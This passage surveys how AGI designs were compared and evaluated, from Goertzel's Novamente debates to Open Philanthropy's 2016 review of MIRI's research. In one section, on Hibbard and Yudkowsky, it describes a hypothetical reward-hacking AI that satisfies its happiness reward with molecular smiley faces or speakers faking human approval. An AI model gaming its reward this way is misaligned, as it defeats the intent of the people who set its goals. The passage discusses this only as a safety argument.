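- The team was leaving some basic engineering until too late. It had no good way to keep knowledge usable as the amount of it grew, or to divide it into modules without cutting useful connections between them.

Waser also thought that Novamente's move into virtual worlds would be either extremely useful or a failure, because it required a kind of learning in which the system had not specialised. He was a sympathetic reader, and his comments were more specific than the objections in Goertzel's book. Goertzel replied that the project had made a lot of progress since Waser saw the documents. Outsiders could not check this without signing the same agreement.

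Richard Loosemore had not read the documents, and said this did not matter to his argument. He believed that intelligence depends on so many interacting mechanisms that nobody can predict the whole from its parts, and that methods like Novamente's would work in small demonstrations and break down in large systems. His example was a simplified belief, "I like cats", to which a system attaches the number 0.75. The number could mean that the system likes cats three-quarters of the time, likes three cats in four, or likes all cats three-quarters as much as it likes its family. A system deciding whether to let a cat jump onto its lap should consider its mood under the first reading, and find out which cat it is under the second.

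Designers could replace the single number with several, for mood, stability over time, special circumstances and so on. Loosemore thought they would eventually have so many numbers that nobody could say what happened to the meaning when the system combined two beliefs. He preferred to let a system develop its own numbers without asking what they meant. This gives up the main advantage of a logic, which is that its designers know why a conclusion follows.

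Loosemore's argument applies to a whole family of designs, so he was right that he did not need Novamente's details to make it. Goertzel claimed that the problem did not exist, rather than that he had a secret solution, so reading confidential documents would not have settled the matter. But Loosemore also admitted that nobody knew whether a sufficiently good logic could be found, and his prediction of failure was only a belief. His own views were hard to evaluate too. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), he had told Yudkowsky that he despaired of explaining exactly what he meant without writing a book. When Porter (2008) attacked Loosemore's views, he said he had skimmed about a third of Loosemore's later posts and found nothing to change his mind. Sceptics of Novamente had to study it much more thoroughly than that.

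Porter's claim about Novamente is a fair explanation of why an intelligent person might not be persuaded, and a reasonable answer to anyone who says flatly that the design cannot work. But it applies just as much to admirers who have not studied the design, and Waser complained about people on the list who praised Novamente without naming any feature that made it special. The claim also gives readers no reason to believe in Novamente's promise. Hanson could reasonably start from the slow progress of AI in general until somebody gave him evidence that Novamente was an exception.

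Whether such a claim protects a design from criticism depends on how much study it requires and on what happens when someone has done that study. Goertzel told Loosemore that a discussion deep enough to change his mind would take dozens of hours, after at least 100 hours with the detailed materials. At 40 hours a week, the reading and discussion would take about a month. That is a third of the time the invented five-person team spent on one evaluation, and a short time for a design that its author thought could lead to AGI. Waser had done a good part of this reading and was not persuaded, and Goertzel accepted that Waser knew enough to criticise the design in detail. On this evidence, Goertzel was not using the claim to avoid criticism, although his secrecy and his view that even his colleagues missed most of the design's subtlety made it easier for others to use it that way.

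On the same list, Loosemore argued that no AGI project could remove all uncertainty in advance, so investors who insisted on proof would never get an AGI. J. Andrew Rogers replied that a project has to look viable to everyone else, and that the designer has to show that it is. Rogers was talking about money, but evaluators are also short of time. A designer who wants 100 hours of it needs to offer them something first, and a small working result would have helped more than another chapter.

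### Criticising a system nobody has specified

Waser had a detailed design to read, but Yudkowsky had much less to work with when he criticised a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested protecting people from a superintelligent machine by giving it the right motives. The machine would learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever earned it a reward, and the reward would be human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected in a draft paper that such a machine might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

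Hibbard and Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, argued about whether Yudkowsky's criticism of Hibbard's reinforcement learning approach was fair. Hibbard said he had never chosen an algorithm. He saw reinforcement learning as a way of stating a problem that many algorithms, including unknown ones, might solve, and he objected that Yudkowsky had attacked a primitive neural network and then blamed the whole approach. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a different algorithm that, in some unspecified way, avoided the flaw. Both complaints are justified, and together they leave a critic with very little to criticise.

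Yudkowsky's best answer was an argument that does not depend on the algorithm. He imagined training a machine on three human smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, labelled as bad ones. The machine later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all the training examples and picks out two of the new things. A rule that accepts anything smile-shaped fits them equally well and picks out five. The machine can easily distinguish a smiley face from a person, but the training examples do not determine whether the difference matters.

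Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn their classification if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and argued that such a machine might build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!", since these would resemble the agreement it had been trained to seek. Hibbard thought it inconsistent to imagine a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to tell the speakers from real human agreement.

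Yudkowsky had shown that reinforcement learning could fail in this way, but Hibbard wanted proof that it must fail. They also had different models of intelligence, and Yudkowsky said he might not have time to explain his own at length. Hibbard accepted that "classify" was a better word than "recognise". He had already given up on fixing in advance how the machine recognises people, because people might change, and he wanted Yudkowsky to criticise his 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same fault and contained no paragraph clear enough to quote, but he offered a footnote and a link to Hibbard's reply.

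### What became of the projects

In 2005 Goertzel estimated that a small, brilliant team with a good design such as Novamente could build an AGI in three to eight years. He never got the money for that team. In May 2008 a participant in the opencog-dev mailing list promised to move large parts of Novamente's internal documentation to OpenCog, its open-source successor. This gradually removed the need for a non-disclosure agreement. A programmer who downloaded OpenCog in November 2009 found code that looked mostly empty, with comments saying that Novamente had not yet released the missing pieces. Meanwhile, the company supported itself by consulting in fields from finance to video games and reinvested its profits in research.

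Yudkowsky's paper came out in 2007 in Goertzel and Pennachin's collection, by then titled *Artificial General Intelligence*. He did not build the system it describes. By 2006 he had told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of a single positive proposal in his 2001 book on making AI safe that he still considered correct. His institute turned to the theory of safe AI. Renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. The funder Open Philanthropy later had MIRI's research reviewed.

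Goertzel kept reading the institute's work and disagreeing with it. In 2010 he criticised what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. One of his arguments was that most other knowledgeable people who knew the institute's views well, such as Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did not accept the idea either. This is reasonable evidence, but Waser's verdict on Novamente was evidence of the same kind. In January 2012 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a long written dialogue with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) starts from a list of points on which they seemed to agree, such as that involuntary death is bad and that technology could prevent it. This made the discussion more orderly than the one in 2002, although the points they agreed on were about the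 future, not the design of a mind.

Wang kept working on NARS, which now has an open-source version called OpenNARS. He and Goertzel had worked for the same employer, found a common language and settled most of their differences, but they still built separate systems.

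## Attempts at shared tests and shared platforms among AGI projects

Goertzel compared designs with Yudkowsky and Wang separately, and each comparison took weeks or longer. If all thirteen projects in Wang's guide evaluated one another this way, they would need 156 evaluations (13 × 12). With a common questionnaire or test, thirteen sets of answers would be enough, one from each project. A common platform would let one team run another's system without rebuilding it. AGI researchers have tried all three, with modest results.

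### Goertzel's questions for designers

In *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, Goertzel (2002) listed questions he hoped other AGI designers would answer. He drew up the list just over two weeks after the last long message about his and Yudkowsky's designs. He asked how each system represents concepts, decides what to attend to, creates new goals and forgets. He also asked practical questions, such as how much memory and processing power the designer thought human-level intelligence would need. One surviving copy has 139 questions under 27 headings.

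Goertzel admitted that the list was "certainly a bit biased toward my own AGI approaches and interests". Many of the questions assume that a system has separate concepts, beliefs, goals and procedures, as Novamente did. Hutter would have had to leave much of the section on concepts blank, because AIXI weighs every program that could explain its experience and has no separate store of concepts. Goertzel said he was more interested in hearing about important questions he had missed than about ones that were irrelevant to somebody's system, so people could correct the bias only by adding questions. The list already had 139, which would take about 70 hours to answer at half an hour each.

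At least one person seems to have accepted the invitation. Another copy of Goertzel's list has 12 items on how a system represents knowledge, while the longer copy has 28. One of the extra items uses Lenat's example "Dracula is a vampire", so whoever added it probably knew Cyc.

Goertzel did not ask what a system had achieved so far or what result would count against its design, so complete answers to his questions would have helped an evaluator understand a rival's theory but not judge whether it was any good.

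The answers that eventually appeared in print were to a different list of questions. At a workshop in May 2006, Stan Franklin suggested that his cognitive architecture, LIDA, could serve as a general framework for comparing AGI designs. Goertzel then wrote a set of simpler questions, mostly in Franklin's terms. *Four Contemporary AGI Designs* (Franklin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2006) contains unedited answers from Franklin, Goertzel, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich, another architecture designer. All four sets of answers fit into eleven pages, so a reader could see in an hour or two where the designs differed. But each man described his own system, and the questions were now closer to Franklin's view of the mind than to Goertzel's.

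### Humphrys's network of minds

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, wanted researchers to share working systems as well as descriptions. In *The World-Wide-Mind* (Humphrys, 2001), he complained that they typically wrote a program to control a robot or simulated creature, used it for one set of experiments and then discarded it. Many also built a new simulated world for each new learning method, which took a lot of work and made the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. He thought AI was too big for any single laboratory, and expected laboratories would never agree on how to divide it up.

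Humphrys proposed that each laboratory put its work on an internet server. A world server would report the state of the world and carry out actions. A mind server would receive that state and suggest an action. If several mind servers suggested different actions, an action-selection server would choose one.

Suppose somebody builds a simulated animal from two minds written in different laboratories. One mind looks for food and suggests moving left, with a weight of 3. The other avoids predators and suggests moving right, with a weight of 8. The action-selection server sends "right" to the world, the world returns its new state, and the cycle starts again. The builder can publish the combination as a single mind for others to use in something larger, without anyone having to see the code inside either original mind.

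Exchanging numerical weights requires much less agreement than sharing a theory, but the two laboratories must still mean the same thing by a weight. If one laboratory's mind uses a scale from 0 to 10 and the other's uses a scale from 0 to 100, an animal controlled by both will obey the second almost every time. Humphrys accepted that this method might suit only systems that do not reason with symbols, and that it could be too early to define a protocol for some other branches of AI.

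AGI projects do not seem to have taken up the scheme. The web version of the proposal, *WWM*, now links to an online coding site called Ancient Brain. However, one of Humphrys's ideas is now common business practice, since companies sell remote access to language models that they keep on their own servers. Remote access makes it easy to test how well a system performs, but it gives little help in finding out why it performs that way.

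### The AGI roadmap

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a common route to AGI, building on two workshops that Laird and Pat Langley had organised on evaluating human-level AI. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the result in 2012 as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The twelve authors included Goertzel, Samsonovich and John Sowa, who had reviewed Guha and Lenat's book on Cyc, as well as specialists in robotics, machine learning and child development. They thought that, apart from the technical and theoretical problems, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

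Sam Adams and his colleagues could not agree on a detailed measure of general intelligence, so their 2012 paper, "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence", adopted a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, that machines should be able to do most of the work people are paid for. The paper also borrowed eight characteristics of suitable tasks and environments, and twelve requirements for an architecture, from John Laird and Robert Wray. It arranged test scenarios by the stages of a child's development.

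| Scenario | What the system must do | What it perceives |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games, including some its developers have never seen | Picture, sound and score |
| Preschool learning | Play, build and talk roughly as a young child does | A real or virtual room |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass its tests | Text and pictures |
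| Story or scene comprehension | Retell a story as a film, or a film in words | Stories, cartoons, films or plays |
| School learning | Study alongside a real high-school class through an avatar | A symbolic description of the classroom |
| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee | The house, through a robot's sensors |

Adams and colleagues refer to seven scenarios but describe only these six, perhaps because they counted the real and virtual preschools separately. The last is named after Steve Wozniak of Apple, who doubted that any robot would ever manage it.

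Adams and colleagues did not choose a single test for everybody, because different approaches develop abilities in different orders. Researchers in robotics and deep learning often start with perception and movement, so a contest that began with video games would suit them. Those who work with logic often start with language and inference, and would be better served by a contest that began in the symbolic classroom. The group therefore refused to put the abilities in any order, and doubted that a competition could ever cover the whole roadmap.

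They also worried that a team could complete a long list of tasks by writing a separate program for each one and a switch to choose between them. They recommended a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks, set in environments that the developers could not know in advance, such as any preschool rather than a particular one.

The roadmap's lack of a fixed order made it acceptable to rival approaches but a poor way to compare them. Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competence and suggested that a system doing well on half of them, in several scenarios, would be very substantial progress. A robot might do well on perception, movement and five other areas, and a reasoning program on the remaining seven. Both teams could claim to be halfway to AGI with systems that had no ability in common, and neither would know whether to learn from the other.

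Adams and colleagues left the roadmap's detailed tasks and measures for later and asked other researchers to help. In 2016 Adams and two other colleagues proposed an "I-athlon". Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, gives it as an example of adding separate results into a total score, as judges do for all-round athletes. Totals are easy to compare, but somebody has to decide how much each event counts, which is the kind of decision the roadmap group had deliberately avoided.

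### What should a common test measure?

Wang, who did not co-write the roadmap, doubts that very different projects can share a test at all. Part of the difficulty is that the meaning of a test result depends on the theory's assumptions, which Wang proposed in 2010 to analyse alongside testing. For example, a test with unlimited time would remove the shortage that NARS is designed to cope with, so a poor score would be weak evidence against his theory. Analysis cannot replace testing, though, because a design with sensible assumptions may still work badly.

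In his 2022 paper, Wang distinguishes a system's score at time *t*, *S*(*t*), from the score's rate of change, *S*′(*t*). Suppose one program scores 90 out of 100 both today and after another month of experience, while a second program rises from 40 to 60. Wang would call the first more skilled and the second more intelligent. He would therefore test systems repeatedly as they learn. The distinction is reasonable, but the rate is hard to measure fairly. The first program could gain at most ten points, however fast it learned, and the second may have improved only because it started with so little knowledge.

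Wang thinks AI systems with very different aims can be compared only on their skill at a particular application, although he accepts comparing NARS with people and animals because they too adapt with limited knowledge and resources. He considers even ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles whose author defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, too specific for NARS. His position is consistent, but it leaves very few AI systems that could be shown to outperform NARS, and a funder choosing between NARS and OpenCog has to compare them somehow. Wang's more useful advice is to use many tests and treat each as one piece of evidence.

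Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, also criticises the usual tests, but for almost the opposite reason. He says researchers have used their intuitions about intelligence to invent artificial tasks, from board games to abstract puzzles. When a machine succeeds, people often find that it exploited the test or memorised similar examples, and decide that the task did not require intelligence after all. Hawkins would prefer to test whether a system can do useful work reliably, using methods from data science, where a bank or insurer needs to know how a model will behave before relying on it.

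For example, a tester could train a system only on material from before a discovery and see whether it produces something equivalent. Hawkins suggests using the paper that introduced Bitcoin, since it combined existing research and needed no laboratory. A tester could also remove everything written in one language about a subject from the training data, then ask the system for a textbook on it in that language. His third test is office work in which the rules occasionally conflict, so the system has to notice the conflict and either ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. In the hardest versions, nobody tells the system where the problem lies.

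Hawkins proposes these tests but reports no results from them. The Bitcoin test would be expensive because somebody would have to retrain a large model from scratch. Hawkins also relies on intuition, since he assumes that an AGI should be a good digital worker. That assumption suits a company selling language models much better than a team trying to copy the neocortex. Wang would say that Hawkins is measuring skill. Wang wants tests that depend less on particular skills, while Hawkins wants tests that are closer to real jobs, so improving a test for one may well make it worse for the other.

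Others are still looking for a common measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes an "AGI Score" based on the tests that psychologists use for separate human abilities, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. Wang had already rejected the idea behind this score, because a robot with completely different senses could be highly intelligent and still fail tests designed for people. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell and Kelly announced a framework from Google DeepMind and a public competition to build tests for it. Google DeepMind also builds the kind of system that these tests would assess, so it has an interest in which abilities they cover.

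### Hyperon as a shared platform

Goertzel's most ambitious attempt at sharing is OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog that he and many co-authors described in a 2023 paper. Hyperon's components share a knowledge network called the Atomspace, and developers write programs for it in a new language, MeTTa. Goertzel and his co-authors want Hyperon to host several approaches, including neural networks, a version of NARS, and probabilistic logic networks (PLN), the successor to Novamente's probabilistic term logic.

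Running PLN and NARS on one platform would let researchers compare how they reason from the same facts. Suppose 80% of the students in a town are cyclists, and 90% of the town's cyclists own helmets. NARS multiplies the two figures and concludes that "students own helmets" has a frequency of 0.72. PLN also considers how common cyclists and helmets are in the whole town. If 20% of the residents cycle and 30% own helmets, PLN's estimate is

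0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

The second part of the sum adds students who own a helmet but do not cycle. NARS leaves them out because its two premises don't cover them, and it gives the conclusion a lower confidence instead. If both premises have a confidence of 0.9, the conclusion has 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.58.

With both systems on Hyperon, a researcher could run thousands of such problems and compare the answers and the time taken. But scoring the answers by how close they came to the true percentage would favour PLN, because frequency in NARS is not an estimate of a share of the population. The shared platform would save researchers from installing two systems and translating facts between them, but it would not settle the old disagreement between Goertzel and Wang about probability.

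Hyperon also requires more work from contributors than Humphrys's proposal did. He wanted existing programs to answer a few standard queries, whereas a team that wants the full benefit of Hyperon has to rewrite its system in MeTTa. In February 2026, Wang still listed OpenCog and NARS as separate projects, so the plan to host NARS had not combined the two.

### Is it wasteful to work separately?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to count AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. Most were in companies and universities, and most published open-source code. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72. Both surveys relied on published information and probably missed some projects, so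 part of the increase may come from better searching. Most projects in 2020 were small or medium-sized (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020), but the largest included DeepMind and Blue Brain, an academic project in Lausanne.

Most of the projects in the 2017 survey shared code, so secrecy cannot be the main reason they so rarely evaluated one another. Some of the dozens of small teams were wasting effort that they should have combined. When ten researchers each build a simple simulated world before they can test an idea, nine of those worlds add very little. But two philosophers have shown that a community can do better when its members work on different theories, even if everyone agrees which theory is the most promising.

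Philip Kitcher made the argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers can each work on theory A, which has a 60% chance of being right, or theory B, which has a 30% chance, and at most one of the theories can be right. If a theory is right, *n* people working on it succeed with probability *n*/(*n* + 3), so each extra person adds less than the one before. These invented figures give the following results.

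| On theory A | On theory B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 46% |
| 8 | 2 | 56% |
| 6 | 4 | 57% |

If all ten researchers choose the more likely theory, A, they get the worst result in the table. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help. Suppose the credit for a success is equally likely to go to anyone working on the successful theory. With everyone on A, each researcher has a 4.6% chance of getting the credit. Someone who moves to B alone has a 7.5% chance, so people keep moving until eight are on A and two are on B. They reach this split without anyone planning it, and it is close to the best division.

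Kitcher assumes that researchers know roughly how likely each theory is to succeed, can move freely between projects, and would all recognise a success. AGI teams, however, disagree about the odds and cannot easily move, and a perfect model of the neocortex would not count as success for a team that wanted a digital worker. Kitcher also assumes in his example that even one person can make some progress. If a design like OpenCogPrime shows its value only once it is fully built, spreading people across 72 projects could leave every team too small to build it.

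In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman dropped the assumption that researchers know how likely each method is to succeed. He simulated scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist tries the method that looks better, sees some colleagues' results, and revises their beliefs by the rules of probability. Early bad luck can put everyone off the better method. For example, a method that works 55% of the time has about a one in ten chance of succeeding three times or fewer in ten trials. If everyone hears about such a result and drops the method, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. But when only some scientists hear about it, the rest keep testing the method and may discover that it works.

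Zollman's example is stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s, two Australian doctors showed that the idea was largely right. In Zollman's simulations, communities that shared fewer results, or whose members held stronger initial opinions, took longer to settle on a method but more often chose the better one. Combining the two was harmful because the scientists stayed divided for too long. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is difficult, with few researchers, few trials or two methods of nearly equal quality. AGI research arguably fits that description, since it has many small teams and very little decisive evidence.

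Zollman's result is a reason to be careful with common tests as well as with mergers. If a theory does poorly at first on a widely watched benchmark, everyone learns of it at once and could abandon a theory that needed more time. Neural network research might have ended in the 1970s if everybody had left when the SRI group did. But the scientists in Zollman's model all agree on what counts as a success, so further trials can eventually lead them to the same conclusion. AGI teams lack that agreement, so they could stay divided indefinitely without learning which of them was right.

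## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research

A funder has to choose between theories whether or not their supporters agree, so it has a reason to pay for an evaluation no single team would find worth its time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, paid for one in 2016. It wanted to know whether to support MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky had written his 2002 theory of general intelligence. By then MIRI was working on mathematics that might make an AGI safe, and few people outside the institute worked on the same questions.

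### Why Karnofsky stopped deferring

People had often asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He had spent more time on the institute than any of his colleagues. As he understood its case, somebody might build an AGI within 20 to 100 years, the AGI would pursue some goal with far more power than people have, and almost any goal would be disastrous unless researchers had first worked out a theory of "Friendliness" to guide the design.

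Karnofsky had thought from the start that this argument skipped important steps. For a long time he gave his objections little weight, because he assumed that he might not understand the subject well enough. After many discussions with the institute's supporters, and with non-supporters who he believed understood the issues, he decided that his objections were not just "layman's misunderstandings" and that the institute had never published a clear answer to them.

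This was a sound reason to stop deferring, because a person who could not construct a theory can still notice that its supporters have not answered a question. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or had no clear written answer.

One of Karnofsky's objections was that a theory of friendliness would not make an AGI safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the proof, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also objected that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps calculates the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would carry out the action it calculated to be best. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work as a tool and would be much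 safer that way.

He did not claim to have refuted the institute's arguments, which he considered too vague to refute. His second objection has held up only in part. Companies now offer language models both as assistants that make suggestions and as agents that act, so the two can be separated as he expected, but many customers want agents.

### A digit of pi that nobody has computed

In 2013 MIRI turned to full-time technical research, mostly on an agenda called Agent Foundations. The agenda's main subject in 2016 was logical uncertainty, which one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers explained using the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, which nobody knows. The digit is fixed, so by the usual rules the probability that it is 7 is either 0 or 1, but a sensible person with limited computing power would say about 1/10. MIRI wanted a theory of probability that allows this answer, because any advanced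 AI will have to reason about calculations it cannot finish.

A second subject was reflection, or how a system can reason about itself. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems show that a consistent logical system strong enough to express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program may be unable to prove the safety of a version that reasons exactly as it does.

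Few academics could judge this work, partly because of how MIRI chose its questions. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, says that the institute looks for questions that do not suit the established methods of computer science, because it expects to contribute more there. This approach makes sense for a small institute, but it meant that a funder would struggle to find anyone who already knew the subject.

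### Five results and two kinds of reviewer

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five. One was a program for reflection in HOL, a system for checking proofs. The other four concerned logical uncertainty. The last of these, logical induction, was so new that MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it secret. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, which would show what an extra researcher might contribute.

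The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy also used four of its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the advisers read each of the first four papers. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed the fifth result after hearing a presentation of it.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. The reviewers assessed whether a paper was new, sound and clear, whether it improved our understanding of reasoning with limited deduction, and how hard it would be for somebody else to get the same results. The advisers judged whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, and how promising the work was compared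 with other research on AI safety. This division was sensible because a logician can check a proof without having an opinion about the dangers of AI.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. Coincidentally, Goertzel had asked anyone who wanted to discuss Novamente seriously to do about 100 hours of reading. At the end of the review, the advisers and the three people responsible for the decision met for a day.

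The advisers were well informed, but they had a research agenda of their own. As MIRI (2016) pointed out, all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work related to that paper. When asked for better approaches than MIRI's, one adviser listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, among others, and admitted that the list was very biased.

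### How far the reviewers agreed

The paper on reflection did best. Its outside reviewer called it exceptionally well written and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers who read it doubted the problem would matter in practice, because they expected AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs. One still rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising than usual.

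"Inductive Coherence", a paper about giving probabilities to mathematical statements, impressed neither outside reviewer. One pointed out that its method needs computing time that grows as an exponential of an exponential, a problem for a theory meant for reasoners with limited time. The other wanted a natural example in which the method gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. Soares accepted the second criticism. He replied to the first that existing ideal theories cannot be computed at all, so a computable method was progress, even if it was very slow.

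Reviewers disagreed most about a paper on learning from delayed results. It concerns a forecaster that predicts the outcomes of longer and longer computations but gets the actual results only much later.

| | First outside reviewer | Second outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Many papers on delayed feedback, at least one of which already allows unlimited delays | No earlier paper on unlimited delays |
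| Who could get the same results | An expert in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof | Any competent graduate student in a day or two |
| The proofs | Several specific gaps, probably repairable | Too much hand-waving |

Both reviewers thought the paper was of little importance, but they disagreed about earlier work on a matter of fact, so at least one of them did not know the relevant literature. Even the better-informed reviewer seems to have missed part of the paper, asking why MIRI had not used a standard method that weights each forecaster by its past record. Soares replied that the paper includes an example designed to make that method fail.

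A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides the answers to 10 questions, a second toss decides the next 100 and a third decides the next 1,000. Nobody learns a group's answers until the end of that group. The first toss comes up tails and the second heads. Each forecast's score is its squared error, so a fully confident wrong answer scores 1 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

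| Forecaster | Total error after 110 questions |
|---|---|
| Always heads | 10 |
| Always tails | 100 |
| Always 50% | 27.5 |

The standard method now gives the most weight to the first forecaster and confidently predicts heads for the next 1,000 questions, although the right forecast is 50%. MIRI's algorithm is supposed to settle on the third forecaster. Soares agreed that the result was not large, but thought it was less trivial than the reviewer had recognised. The reviewer was right about the gaps, though, and Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, published clarifications.

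### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on Agent Foundations. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, much more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if somebody built transformative AI with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) within 20 years.

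Open Philanthropy nevertheless recommended a one-year grant of $500,000. It had also considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Several of its reasons for making a grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been among the first to explain in detail why it might be hard to give an AI the right values, it had drawn other people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

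Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these subjects the longest and was the most optimistic adviser. He may have seen value that the others missed, or long involvement may have made him too generous, and people who knew less than he did could not easily tell which. Few other funders would support MIRI even if it was right, so a modest grant kept an unusual approach going. Kitcher's argument for dividing researchers between theories also supports this decision.

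Karnofsky was one of the three people whose judgement the grant page describes. In 2012 he had thought that withholding money from the institute would probably be better for its mission. His view had since changed considerably, although he still had doubts about the institute's research.

### What MIRI had predicted

MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them, an unusually good way to test whether a criticised team understands its critics. His forecasts for the outside reviewers were as follows.

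| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| Delayed results | 35% | 57% | 8% | Of little importance |

Soares correctly expected a cool reception for the last two. He was too pessimistic about the paper about reflection. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

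MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the institute had made real progress. If so, the reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. If a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the research is good, and good research gets a cool reception 90% of the time and poor research 95% of the time, a cool reception lowers the funder's estimate only to 49%. If good research gets a cool reception only 40% of the time, the same reviews lower it to 30%. MIRI's prediction could well have been true, but it gave Open Philanthropy no better way to judge the research. A sceptical funder is entitled to offer less money to an institute whose work outsiders have to take on trust.

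Yudkowsky objected more specifically to one of the questions. He thought that ideas useful for safety would be very simple, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would believe they could have thought of them too. A result that a student could prove in two days might therefore be valuable because somebody had asked the right question. This is a fair warning against judging research by its difficulty, but many worthless results are also easy to prove, so the simplicity of MIRI's papers was not evidence of their value.

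Soares attributed most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He thought it would be very hard to make a highly intelligent system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he had more hope than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. None of the five papers was evidence for either belief, so reviewing them more carefully would not have resolved the disagreement.

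### Logical induction and the second grant

MIRI's best argument was the fifth result. The two papers that had done worst with reviewers each solved half of a problem. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities that are consistent with logic, so the probabilities of claims that exclude one another add up to no more than 1. The method in the paper on delayed results takes account of patterns, so a reasoner that has seen many digits of π gives each possible value of a distant digit the same chance. Soares found the papers interesting mainly because the obvious methods for the two halves did not work together.

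Logical induction combines them by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each claim has a ticket that pays $1 if somebody proves the claim, and the prices must leave no trader with a practical strategy for making unlimited profits at limited risk. Suppose the tickets for the ten possible values of a digit cost 12 cents each. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.20 but pays out only $1, because logic allows the digit only one value, so these prices cannot last. If the ticket for 7 costs 30 cents and the others cost less, the total can be exactly $1. But a trader who sells the 7 ticket for digit after digit will gain an average of about 20 cents on each if the digits follow a pattern in which about one in ten is a 7, so that price has to fall towards 10 cents.

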